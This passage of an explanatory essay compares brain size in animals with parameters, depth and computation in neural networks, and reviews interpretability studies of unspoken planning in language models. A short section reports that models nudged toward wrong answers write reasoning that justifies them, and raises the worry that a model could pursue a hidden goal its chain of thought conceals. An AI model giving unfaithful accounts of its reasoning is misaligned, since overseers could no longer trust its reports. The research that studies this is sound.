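Studies of *Portia* alone cannot show how brain size affects the depth and range of plans. The two-track experiments offered only two routes, whereas ten successive junctions with two branches each would offer 1,024. More neurons could help an animal compare many routes at once or remember which ones it had already rejected. But an animal with few neurons might still make a longer plan by checking one route after another, if it had enough time and could keep track of its place. *Portia* is certainly slow, and Cross and Jackson counted only trials in which the spider spent at least ten minutes on top of the tower.

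The spider's plans may not reach very far. In Tarsitano and Jackson's experiment, 35% of the spiders that chose the correct pole gave up before reaching the dish with the prey, at a fairly steady rate along the way. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that these spiders either lost their way or lost interest. Only losing their way would be a sign of limited planning, and even that might have nothing to do with how many neurons they have.

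Researchers could reasonably look for an effect of brain size among the 15 spider-eating species, since all of them can choose between two routes. They could count each species' neurons, then add junctions and hide parts of the track until the spiders' choices were no better than chance. They would also need to test the spiders on problems unrelated to hunting, to measure the range of their plans as well as the depth. This could show whether extra neurons help at the scale of a spider's brain, but only comparisons among birds and mammals could show whether a billion neurons allow longer plans than a hundred million.

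## What in a neural network corresponds to brain size?

A spider that checks one route after another needs time and memory as well as neurons. Biologists rarely have to specify which resource they mean by brain size, because a larger brain usually has more cells, more connections and more room for memories. Engineers can change each of these separately in a neural network. They can also double the number of parameters without adding computation steps, or triple the steps without adding parameters. Several quantities could therefore correspond to brain size, and the same networks rank differently depending on which one is used.

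### Parameters and neurons

Total parameter count is the usual counterpart to brain size. Both are single numbers that limit how much the system can store. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers to name handwritten digits in many versions of the same task, each with the pixels and labels scrambled differently. The number of versions a classifier could learn rose in proportion to its size. But the extra parameters stored more ready-made responses, which is closer to habit than to flexible planning.

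Even the match between a parameter and a synapse is loose. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron. Predicting the neuron's output to the millisecond from the signals arriving at its synapses took a network five to eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The response of these receptors depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses.

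One biological neuron can therefore do the work of many artificial ones. But this doesn't give us a general ratio for converting between them, because other kinds of neuron may be simpler and a brain may not need millisecond precision for most of what it does.

Networks also use the same parameter in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies one small set of weights across the whole picture, whereas a brain has separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Parameter counts therefore make such a network look smaller than a brain that does the same work.

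### Active parameters

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It is more than twice as large as a conventional 300-billion-parameter model by total parameters, but about an eighth as large by parameters used per token.

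A network's total parameter count matches a neuron count better than its active parameter count does, since biologists count all of an animal's neurons whether or not they are firing. The active parameter count is closer to the energy a brain uses, because it determines how much arithmetic each token takes. But an animal has to find food to run its brain, whereas ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for its active parameters.

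Neither count reflects how many steps the network can take in sequence. Experts run in parallel, so doubling their number gives a model more parameters to draw on but no more sequential steps in which to plan ahead.

### Using the same parameters again

Running the same layers repeatedly gives a network more steps of computation without adding parameters. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of this repetition in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead.

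Their own design, DRC, consists of memory modules that preserve the layout of the board. In DRC(3,3), three modules with separate parameters form a stack, and the network runs through the whole stack three times before each move. Extra modules add parameters, while extra runs add only steps. Guez and colleagues compared it with other designs after a billion steps of play, on levels the networks had not seen in training:

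| Network | Parameters | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 million | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 million | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | 2.2 million | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 million | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 million | 56% |

The ResNet is a feedforward network, so information passes through it once per move and none carries over to the next. It has 26 times as many parameters as DRC(3,3) but failed four times as often. Three of the networks have about 2 million parameters each, but their scores range from 74% to 99%.

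Repetition alone doesn't explain the results either. The LSTM has the same arrangement of stacks and repeats as DRC(3,3), but it flattens the board into a list of numbers and does much worse. I2A, ATreeC and VIN also do worse, even though their designers modelled their structures on planning.

Guez and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing up nine module runs per move. DRC(1,9) runs one module nine times, so it has exactly as many parameters as DRC(1,1), which runs it once. They plot learning curves for both but give no figure for the gap. DRC(1,9) did worse than DRC(3,3), so more parameters helped when the number of module runs stayed the same. DRC(9,1), which runs nine separate modules once each, learned slowly at first but ended up about equal to DRC(3,3) on ordinary levels and ahead on harder ones, by 94% to 91.5%.

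Combining stacking and repeating seems to matter most on unfamiliar problems. DRC(3,3) has 17% more parameters than DRC(1,1) but does about three times as much computation. When tested with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1). Guez and colleagues define planning by this kind of behaviour, so their results alone cannot show that the networks represent the future.

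Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, made a cleaner comparison of parameters and repetition. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has only two layers, which it applies over and over to improve a draft answer. The model works in up to 16 rounds. In the standard version each round passes through the equivalent of 42 layers, so two layers do the work of 672. She tested several versions on very hard Sudokus, along with HRM, the more complicated model that TRM was meant to simplify:

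| Model | Parameters | Layers applied per round | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| TRM with fewer loops | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| TRM with four layers | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| HRM | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |

Running fewer loops lowered TRM's score by nearly 14 points without changing the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters at a similar depth lowered the score by about 8 points. The benefit of depth also depends on how the network is trained. When training adjusted the parameters using only the last step of the loop, the score dropped to 56.5%, with the same number of parameters and the same depth.

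Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*) then gained another 3.8 points by changing how the model updates its memory, without adding parameters, data or computation. In their runs, a plain loop with a single memory got more than 99% of its training puzzles right but at most 57.4% of new ones. Networks of this size can evidently either memorise puzzles or learn to solve them, depending on details that parameter count and depth don't capture.

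Small looped networks also did well on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A TRM with 7 million parameters solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large language models of the time, which had over 10,000 times as many parameters. *LoopViT* (2026) describes a network with 3.8 million parameters and 20 to 28 loops that scored 60.1% on ARC-AGI-1. It also describes a version with 11.2 million parameters that beat a group of networks with 73 million parameters in total.

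The comparison favors the small networks because they train specifically for puzzles like these. They use what *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) calls "heavy data augmentation", and the *LoopViT* network adjusts its parameters to each task before answering. A large language model also needs parameters for history, grammar and everything else it has learned, and the best ones have since outperformed the small networks. Sudoku also tests search more than planning. Finding a path through a maze is closer to planning, and TRM solved 85% of a set of hard mazes.

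Brain size is at best a loose guide to how many serial steps of computation a brain can perform. A brain can keep passing signals around its loops for as long as the animal waits before acting, so the number of steps depends on time as well as anatomy.

### Working memory

A network's state is the information it keeps from earlier inputs and can use for its next output, so it is the closest equivalent to working memory. In a second experiment, Kirsch and colleagues showed each network a series of labelled images from a scrambled task, then asked it to label a new one. The network's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn the task only by storing information in its state.

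After 99 examples, a transformer (the design behind most language models) labelled 74% of digits correctly, while an LSTM, an older design with a smaller state, labelled 25% correctly. On pictures of clothing, which neither had seen in training, they scored 62% and 28%. Kirsch and colleagues then varied the state size in several designs. Networks with states of the same size learned about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed markedly.

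In an LSTM, the state is a list of numbers whose length engineers fix in advance. In a transformer, it grows with the amount of input:

state size ∝ numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × tokens read

A transformer that reads twice as much text has twice the state with the same parameters, but an animal's working memory doesn't grow when it looks at more things. Biologists also have to measure working memory by testing behaviour, so in animals it is an ability that brain size might predict, whereas in a network it is part of the design.

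State size may still be more relevant to planning than parameter count. A planner has to remember where each option leads while it considers the next one, and Lind and Jon-And base their argument against planning in animals on poor memory for sequences, not on low neuron counts. However, Kirsch and colleagues tested learning rather than planning, and parameters mattered in their experiments too. Their transformer switched from memorising tasks to learning new ones only when it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

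In later work on puzzles, bigger memories have had mixed results, and they help only if the network learns to use them. Glass and colleagues cite Sapunov's finding that a small looped transformer fails at hard Sudokus unless it has extra memory slots. But they also note that TRM's score fell from 87.4% to 77.6% when Jolicoeur-Martineau gave it more memories.

### Time to think and time to train

Run-time computation is all the work a network does between receiving a problem and answering it. A trained network can often do better with more of it. According to Glass and colleagues, Krishna and others found that TRM solved more hard Sudokus when it ran far longer than in training. Extra steps before the first move also helped DRC networks.

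A separate program can also do the extra computation. Guez and colleagues combined DRC(1,1) with a hand-written tree search, which used the network's preferences to decide which moves to explore first. The combination solved 94% of the hardest Sokoban levels in ten hours. DRC(9,1), a larger network acting alone, solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, brought this approach to language models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the extra reward-based training that reasoning models go through, rather than from run-time computation.

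Run-time computation corresponds most closely to an animal's thinking time, such as the ten minutes or more that the spider *Portia* spends on its tower. Thinking for longer doesn't make the spider's brain bigger, so run-time computation doesn't correspond to brain size, even if it turns out to matter more for planning.

Training computation measures something different again. For the main stage of a language model's training, a common rule of thumb is:

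operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ operations, and so does training one a fifth as large on five times as much text. Training compute therefore combines a model's size with the amount of its training, rather like multiplying an animal's brain size by the length of its education.

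The capabilities that a given amount of training compute produces also change quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would achieve what took 3.6 × 10²⁷ in 2024.

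The conversion factor needed to correct for this would depend on the size of the training run, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

Later training can also change what a model does while barely changing its ability to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which include pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before that later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. These scores measure general capability, not planning, but they are a reason not to infer either from the scale of pretraining.

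### A brain without a body

Biologists correct brain size for body size because some neurons only serve the body. Similarly, a neural network can use many of its parameters to handle inputs and outputs.

The DRC networks show how large this effect can be. By a rough count from their published dimensions, one layer contains about four fifths of DRC(3,3)'s parameters in Sokoban. That layer reads the final state of the board so that the network can pick a move. The network has 2.0 million parameters in Sokoban and 5.1 million in MiniPacman, a maze game with a larger grid, although its three-module core is the same in both. Most of the increase comes from the reading layer, which has more squares to cover. The MiniPacman network is more than twice as large but no better equipped to plan, much as a gorilla needs some of its extra brain to run a bigger body.

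Language models have a milder version of the same problem. They need parameters to convert tokens into numbers and back, and a larger vocabulary requires more of these parameters. Researchers who study how performance changes with size sometimes exclude them, which is sensible, but an equivalent of relative brain size would also require an expected value. Jerison could estimate the expected brain size of a 65 kg mammal because evolution had produced many mammals of different sizes. A similar trend line for networks would mostly reflect what companies could afford, so a model might be far above it only because its developer had more money.

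Subtracting the inputs and outputs still leaves parameters in the core that serve purposes other than planning. In a language model, the core handles spelling, facts and grammar as well as any planning, and nobody can yet divide its parameters neatly between these functions.

### Model capacity

Hubinger and colleagues write about "model capacity", the range of algorithms that training can find, rather than choosing a single measure. Capacity depends on a network's design as well as its parameters. In their example, a network that simply stores a separate answer for every input could never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it grew, because it cannot search. They expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in. Such a network can save intermediate results and return to them, which gives it more time to finish a search before it has to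 act.

Greater capacity makes it more likely that the algorithms a network can implement include a mesa-optimizer, but training also has to reach it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that generally improve its score. Part of a search algorithm may not improve the score at all, in which case there is no gradual path to the whole algorithm. A network could therefore have ample capacity for a planner and never become one. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

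They also describe a pressure in the opposite direction. A network with few parameters has to get as much performance as it can from them, which favours compact solutions, and search can be very compact. If the way through a maze involves 10,000 choices between left and right, storing the route takes 10,000 bits. A maze ten times as long takes ten times as many bits, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays the same length. A tight limit on size could therefore push training towards search, while a larger network could have room to memorise the route.

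So the theory predicts that planning won't simply increase with size. A very small network can't hold a search algorithm, a somewhat larger one may have to rely on search, and a still larger one has room for both search and memorised answers. What the largest network does depends on the training task and other pressures. For example, Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because using a ready response is quicker than searching for one.

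It is unclear from the experiments whether adding parameters favours memorising or learning. TRM did worse on new Sudokus with twice the parameters, perhaps because the extra capacity made memorising easier. But when Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on many scrambled tasks, larger ones moved from memorising to learning. This may be because TRM trained on variations of only 1,000 Sudokus, which a network with a few million parameters can memorise, while the transformers trained on far more tasks than they could store. If so, the size at which a network stops relying on memory depends on how varied its training is, and networks with the same parameter count could use search on one task and memorised answers on another.

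## Do language models plan more as they grow?

Developers release language model families that include models of different sizes, so researchers can check directly whether planning increases with parameter count. Most of these checks look for unspoken planning, in which a model selects a later word in advance without writing anything about it. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the rhyme scheme determines how a line's last word must sound before the model starts the line.

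In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model had thought of the rhyme before reaching the last word, Lindsey's team used a transcoder, an extra network that breaks a model's activity down into features, most of which respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

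*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises two further results from that study. When Lindsey's team injected a feature for an unrelated word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

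This is better evidence of planning than any of the tool experiments with ravens or crows, because the team changed the supposed plan and saw the behaviour change with it. But a study of one model can't show whether larger models plan more, and Anthropic hasn't published this model's parameter count.

### "An" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say that a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

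The second condition excludes many cases. A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably doesn't influence that word.

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test, because the model must write "a" or "an" before the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that promote "an", and the model writes "an accountant".

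The full test had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 353 called for "a". A model could get 77% right by always choosing "a", so the "an" cases matter most. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion chose it in some of the cases that called for it, and the 14-billion model chose it in more than 80% of them.

When Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero, the models became worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features by five helped in cases where the models had failed, while boosting randomly chosen features did not. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features made much difference when the right word was "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

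Another possible explanation is that the "accountant" feature happens to resemble the model's internal code for "an" and so promotes it directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the planning features could act only directly. The effect became much weaker, so the model evidently needs the intermediate features to get from the noun to the article.

The small models failed even when they could work out what was coming. In a similar test, the models read that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and had to continue with "is" or "are". The small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb. This is good evidence that something closer to planning than to general knowledge improves with size.

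Still, this planning is very modest. The plan reaches only one word ahead, and training text surely contains "an accountant" many times, so the model may have learned the connection as an automatic response. Hanna and Ameisen think that models acquire planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks, which would fall short of flexible planning.

### Longer plans in couplets

The Qwen3 models planned much less when they wrote verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

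The researchers tested for backward planning by checking whether the altered lines led up to the new rhyme better than the original lines did. They kept the alteration in place, removed the last word from both versions and let the model fill it in. The model chose the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the new wording did not seem to help.

The features suggest that this is because the ending has little effect on how the model writes most of the line. As the end approaches, features that detect it cause the model to retrieve the sound it needs from the first line. This is close to improvisation, although the largest models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", before reaching the rhyme.

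Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the plan?*, concluding that unspoken planning starts at 1 billion parameters or below. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After a model had written a couplet, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, a line might read "And stood for years, enduring every", with "trick" removed. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests they had written the line to fit that rhyme. Larger models generally did better.

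The two tests could disagree because Hanna and Ameisen's models could still see the first line and were still affected by the altered features, so a slight hint in the wording might have made no difference. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to such hints, but it may also detect the poem's subject. A first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it.

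Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using questions with answers such as "elephant" or "whale". They took the average difference in a model's activity between questions about the two animals and added it at the question mark, a method called steering. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and similar changes appeared in all 23 models.

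This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest Qwen3 models always choose "a". The prompts may explain some of the difference. Hanna and Ameisen began each prompt with one random example, which usually contained "a". Maar and colleagues used two examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and kept only questions small models found easy. Their steering may also have changed the article directly, since it came from questions that differed in both noun and article. Either way, planning is unlikely to begin at the same number of parameters for every prompt.

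### Information a model has but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict a couplet's final word from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. They compared these with probes trained on activity at the first token of the new line.

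The advantage of the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, but not in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Taken alone, these results would suggest that models in all three families plan more as they grow.

But a probe can find information that the model does not use, so Ma and Rui also tested the effect of changing the model's activity. They might take a line ending in "fright", replace the model's activity at one position with its activity from the same line ending in "fear", and see whether the couplet rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this changed the rhyme to match the new word when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Each figure comes from 100 couplets based on five pairs of lines.

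| Model | Altered at the last word | Altered at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
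| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Altering a single layer there redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of couplets, although with only five pairs of lines the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. Altering only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of couplets, about nine tenths of the peak. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

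In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme could be read at the line break, but altering it had almost no effect. Both models kept referring back to the word at the end of the first line.

The steady rise for Qwen3 in the middle column may only mean that larger Qwen3 models are better at rhyming, not that they plan more. Turning "fright" into "fear" changes the word that the model has to rhyme with, so a model that improvised its last word would also rhyme with "fear". The same problem affects Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word, so their case for planning depends more on the words before the rhyme. Even Gemma-3-27B may store only a sound at the line break, not a specific word.

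Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and in some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. They then replaced the model's activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model then wrote about that second animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

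Probes can also mislead researchers who are looking for options that a model considered and rejected. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a probe able to identify the chosen option may also predict the other one by elimination, even if the model never represented it.

### Why a failed test does not rule out planning

Altering the line break has no effect if the model stores its plan elsewhere. The model can use the end of the first line directly when it produces later words, and it might not choose the last word of the second line until halfway through that line. An experimenter who looked only at the line break would miss both possibilities.

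Even Gemma-3-27B has a second way to plan a rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked it from looking back at the line break, the last word of the first line, or both. It still rhymed and planned well when they blocked only one, but did badly when they blocked both.

Jacopin looked for planning at the line break in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced all of a model's activity there with its activity on a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%, so any plan at that position has very little influence on the rhyme.

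In another experiment, Jacopin boosted features for a chosen word at the line break. In 703 of 720 lines, the model began the line with that word, and the rhyme stayed the same. The intervention was therefore strong enough to affect the model, but it changed the next word rather than a plan for the last one. He calls his results a boundary condition rather than a refutation of the Claude study, partly because his features came from transcoders that may miss plans.

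A model that improvises in verse may still plan in other tasks. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both represented a later word and influenced the words before it. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to produce that word.

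Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 didn't clearly fit either label. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. If they had tested only rhyming, they would have concluded that this model doesn't plan.

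### Family, training data and post-training

Differences between model families can outweigh differences in size. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B but had little effect in the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times as large as Gemma-2-9B.

Ma and Rui don't know why. It may be partly because Gemma-3 splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and make no use of the line break, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

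Training data probably matters as well. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 could choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before writing a noun. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few planning features were active. They suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is too weak. In Chinese, which Qwen3 handles well, they replaced the features for a planned noun with those for another noun and checked whether the measure word before it changed to match. A measure word works like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". It changed in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, though the test used only ten sentences.

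Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change planning without changing the parameter count. Nainani and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-2B without this training on the 24 tasks they had classified. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The comparison favours the post-trained model because they had chosen tasks it could solve, but that doesn't explain why the other version failed only on planning tasks. In some of the failures, the model planned for the wrong thing. In one, it represented both the right continuation and a wrong one, and it wrote the correct formula once the team suppressed the wrong one.

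Other evidence on post-training is mixed. Post-training raised most of Maar and colleagues' planning scores, but in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, post-trained models were much better at choosing "is" and slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, because choosing "is" involved counting animals, which resembles the mathematics that post-training emphasises, while choosing an article resembles ordinary text.

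The training objective may have a smaller effect. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to predict one token at a time with models trained to predict several. Predicting several made the models modestly less short-sighted, but how far ahead their activity carried information depended on the task. The study measured information in the models, which doesn't show that the models used it.

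Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it doesn't have to continue from its mistake, because the training text supplies "an". In reinforcement learning, a model often has to continue from its own words and gets a lower reward if they lead to a poor result. If they are right, two models of the same size could differ in planning because one had more reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

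### Plans written out in words

A reasoning model writes out steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It can use these steps as notes, so it may be able to plan in writing what it can't plan silently. If so, its planning ability would depend on how much computation it uses at run time as well as on its size. Hanna and Ameisen switched off chain-of-thought reasoning in tests where it might have interfered, so their results apply only to planning that the model doesn't write out.

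A written plan may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They argue that such a model must have represented the answer internally before it wrote the reasoning, which would be unspoken planning. If so, someone who reads only the chain of thought could miss the plan behind it. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model could pursue a hidden goal in the same way, but they saw little complex planning in Qwen3.

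### What parameter count predicts

In larger models of the same family, an upcoming word is more likely to influence the word before it. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3, where small models had the answer but produced the wrong verb. Larger models in a family usually also have more layers, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of extra parameters from those of extra serial computation. The change can be abrupt. Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters didn't use the line break, but the 27-billion-parameter model relied on it heavily.

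Parameter count is a poor guide to planning ability across model families. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B both have about 30 billion parameters but behave differently on these tests. The tests cover a narrow range of abilities, mostly choosing an article, a verb or a rhyme, and the largest model compared has 70 billion parameters. They can't show how far ahead today's largest models plan without writing anything down, or whether those models can plan this way on unfamiliar problems.

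## What would show that a network is a mesa-optimizer?

A language model that prepares a rhyme before it writes the line is planning, but it may not be a mesa-optimizer. To show that it is one, researchers would have to look inside the network and find the options it searches through, the way it scores them, and its objective. They have come closest with a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than any of those language models.

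### Pushing boxes

Each level has four boxes and four targets on a small grid, and walking into a box pushes it one square if nothing is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Boxes can also block corridors or one another, so a push that looks like progress may ruin the level many moves later.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) network on 900,000 levels. In this design, which comes from Guez and colleagues, three memory modules run three times before each move. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its programmers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, so any planning it does comes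 from training.

Taufeeque's team also corrected an earlier comparison of network sizes. Guez and colleagues had reported 2.0 million parameters for DRC(3,3) and 52.6 million for the ResNet that it beat. Taufeeque's team counted 1.29 million and 3.07 million in their own versions, and Guez's team confirmed to them that some of the published figures were misprints. The ResNet was therefore probably two or three times as large as DRC(3,3), not 26 times. It still solved only 59% of medium-difficulty levels in the new experiments, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3).

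### Time to think

The earliest evidence that these networks plan comes from giving them extra processing time before their first move. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network processed the same picture several times. A search could use this time to get further, while a stored response would not need it. With the extra steps, the DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a plain LSTM did not improve.

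Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 percentage points with six extra steps, and a slightly smaller gain with more than 16. They found that waiting helped the network avoid early mistakes that it could not undo. On levels that it could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

The network also delays without being forced to, sometimes walking the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses points. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. The team then trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks often stood still where the original would have walked in a circle, which suggests that training favoured the delay itself.

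None of this shows that the network compares options. Extra time would help any calculation that takes several rounds, and this network passes detailed information across the board only one square per operation, so it may just need time to connect a box with a distant target. The levels on which it needed more time were also not the ones that required more work from A*, a standard search algorithm, so if the network does search, it does so differently from A*.

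### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens during the extra time by training probes to read a network's activity. They used a DRC(3,3) network that they had trained separately. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the network's activity for that square.

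*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that probes of the network's activity scored above 0.8 for the player's steps and 0.86 for the pushes, where 1 is perfect. Probes given only the board scored about 0.2 and 0.25. The first set of probes was therefore reading something the network had computed rather than solving the puzzle on its own.

The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In one level shown in the summary, the shortest route for one box runs along a corridor. That route can't work, because the player would have to get below the box to push it up to the target, and the box would be blocking the way. The arrows first follow the corridor and then switch to a longer route. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target. One box can't reach any other target, and the arrows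 for the other soon move elsewhere.

When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well. This suggests that the network was improving a plan while it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on hard levels, their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. They also tested a smaller DRC network, with a single module that runs once before each move. Its plans were good for the next few pushes but worse for distant ones.

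### Changing the plan

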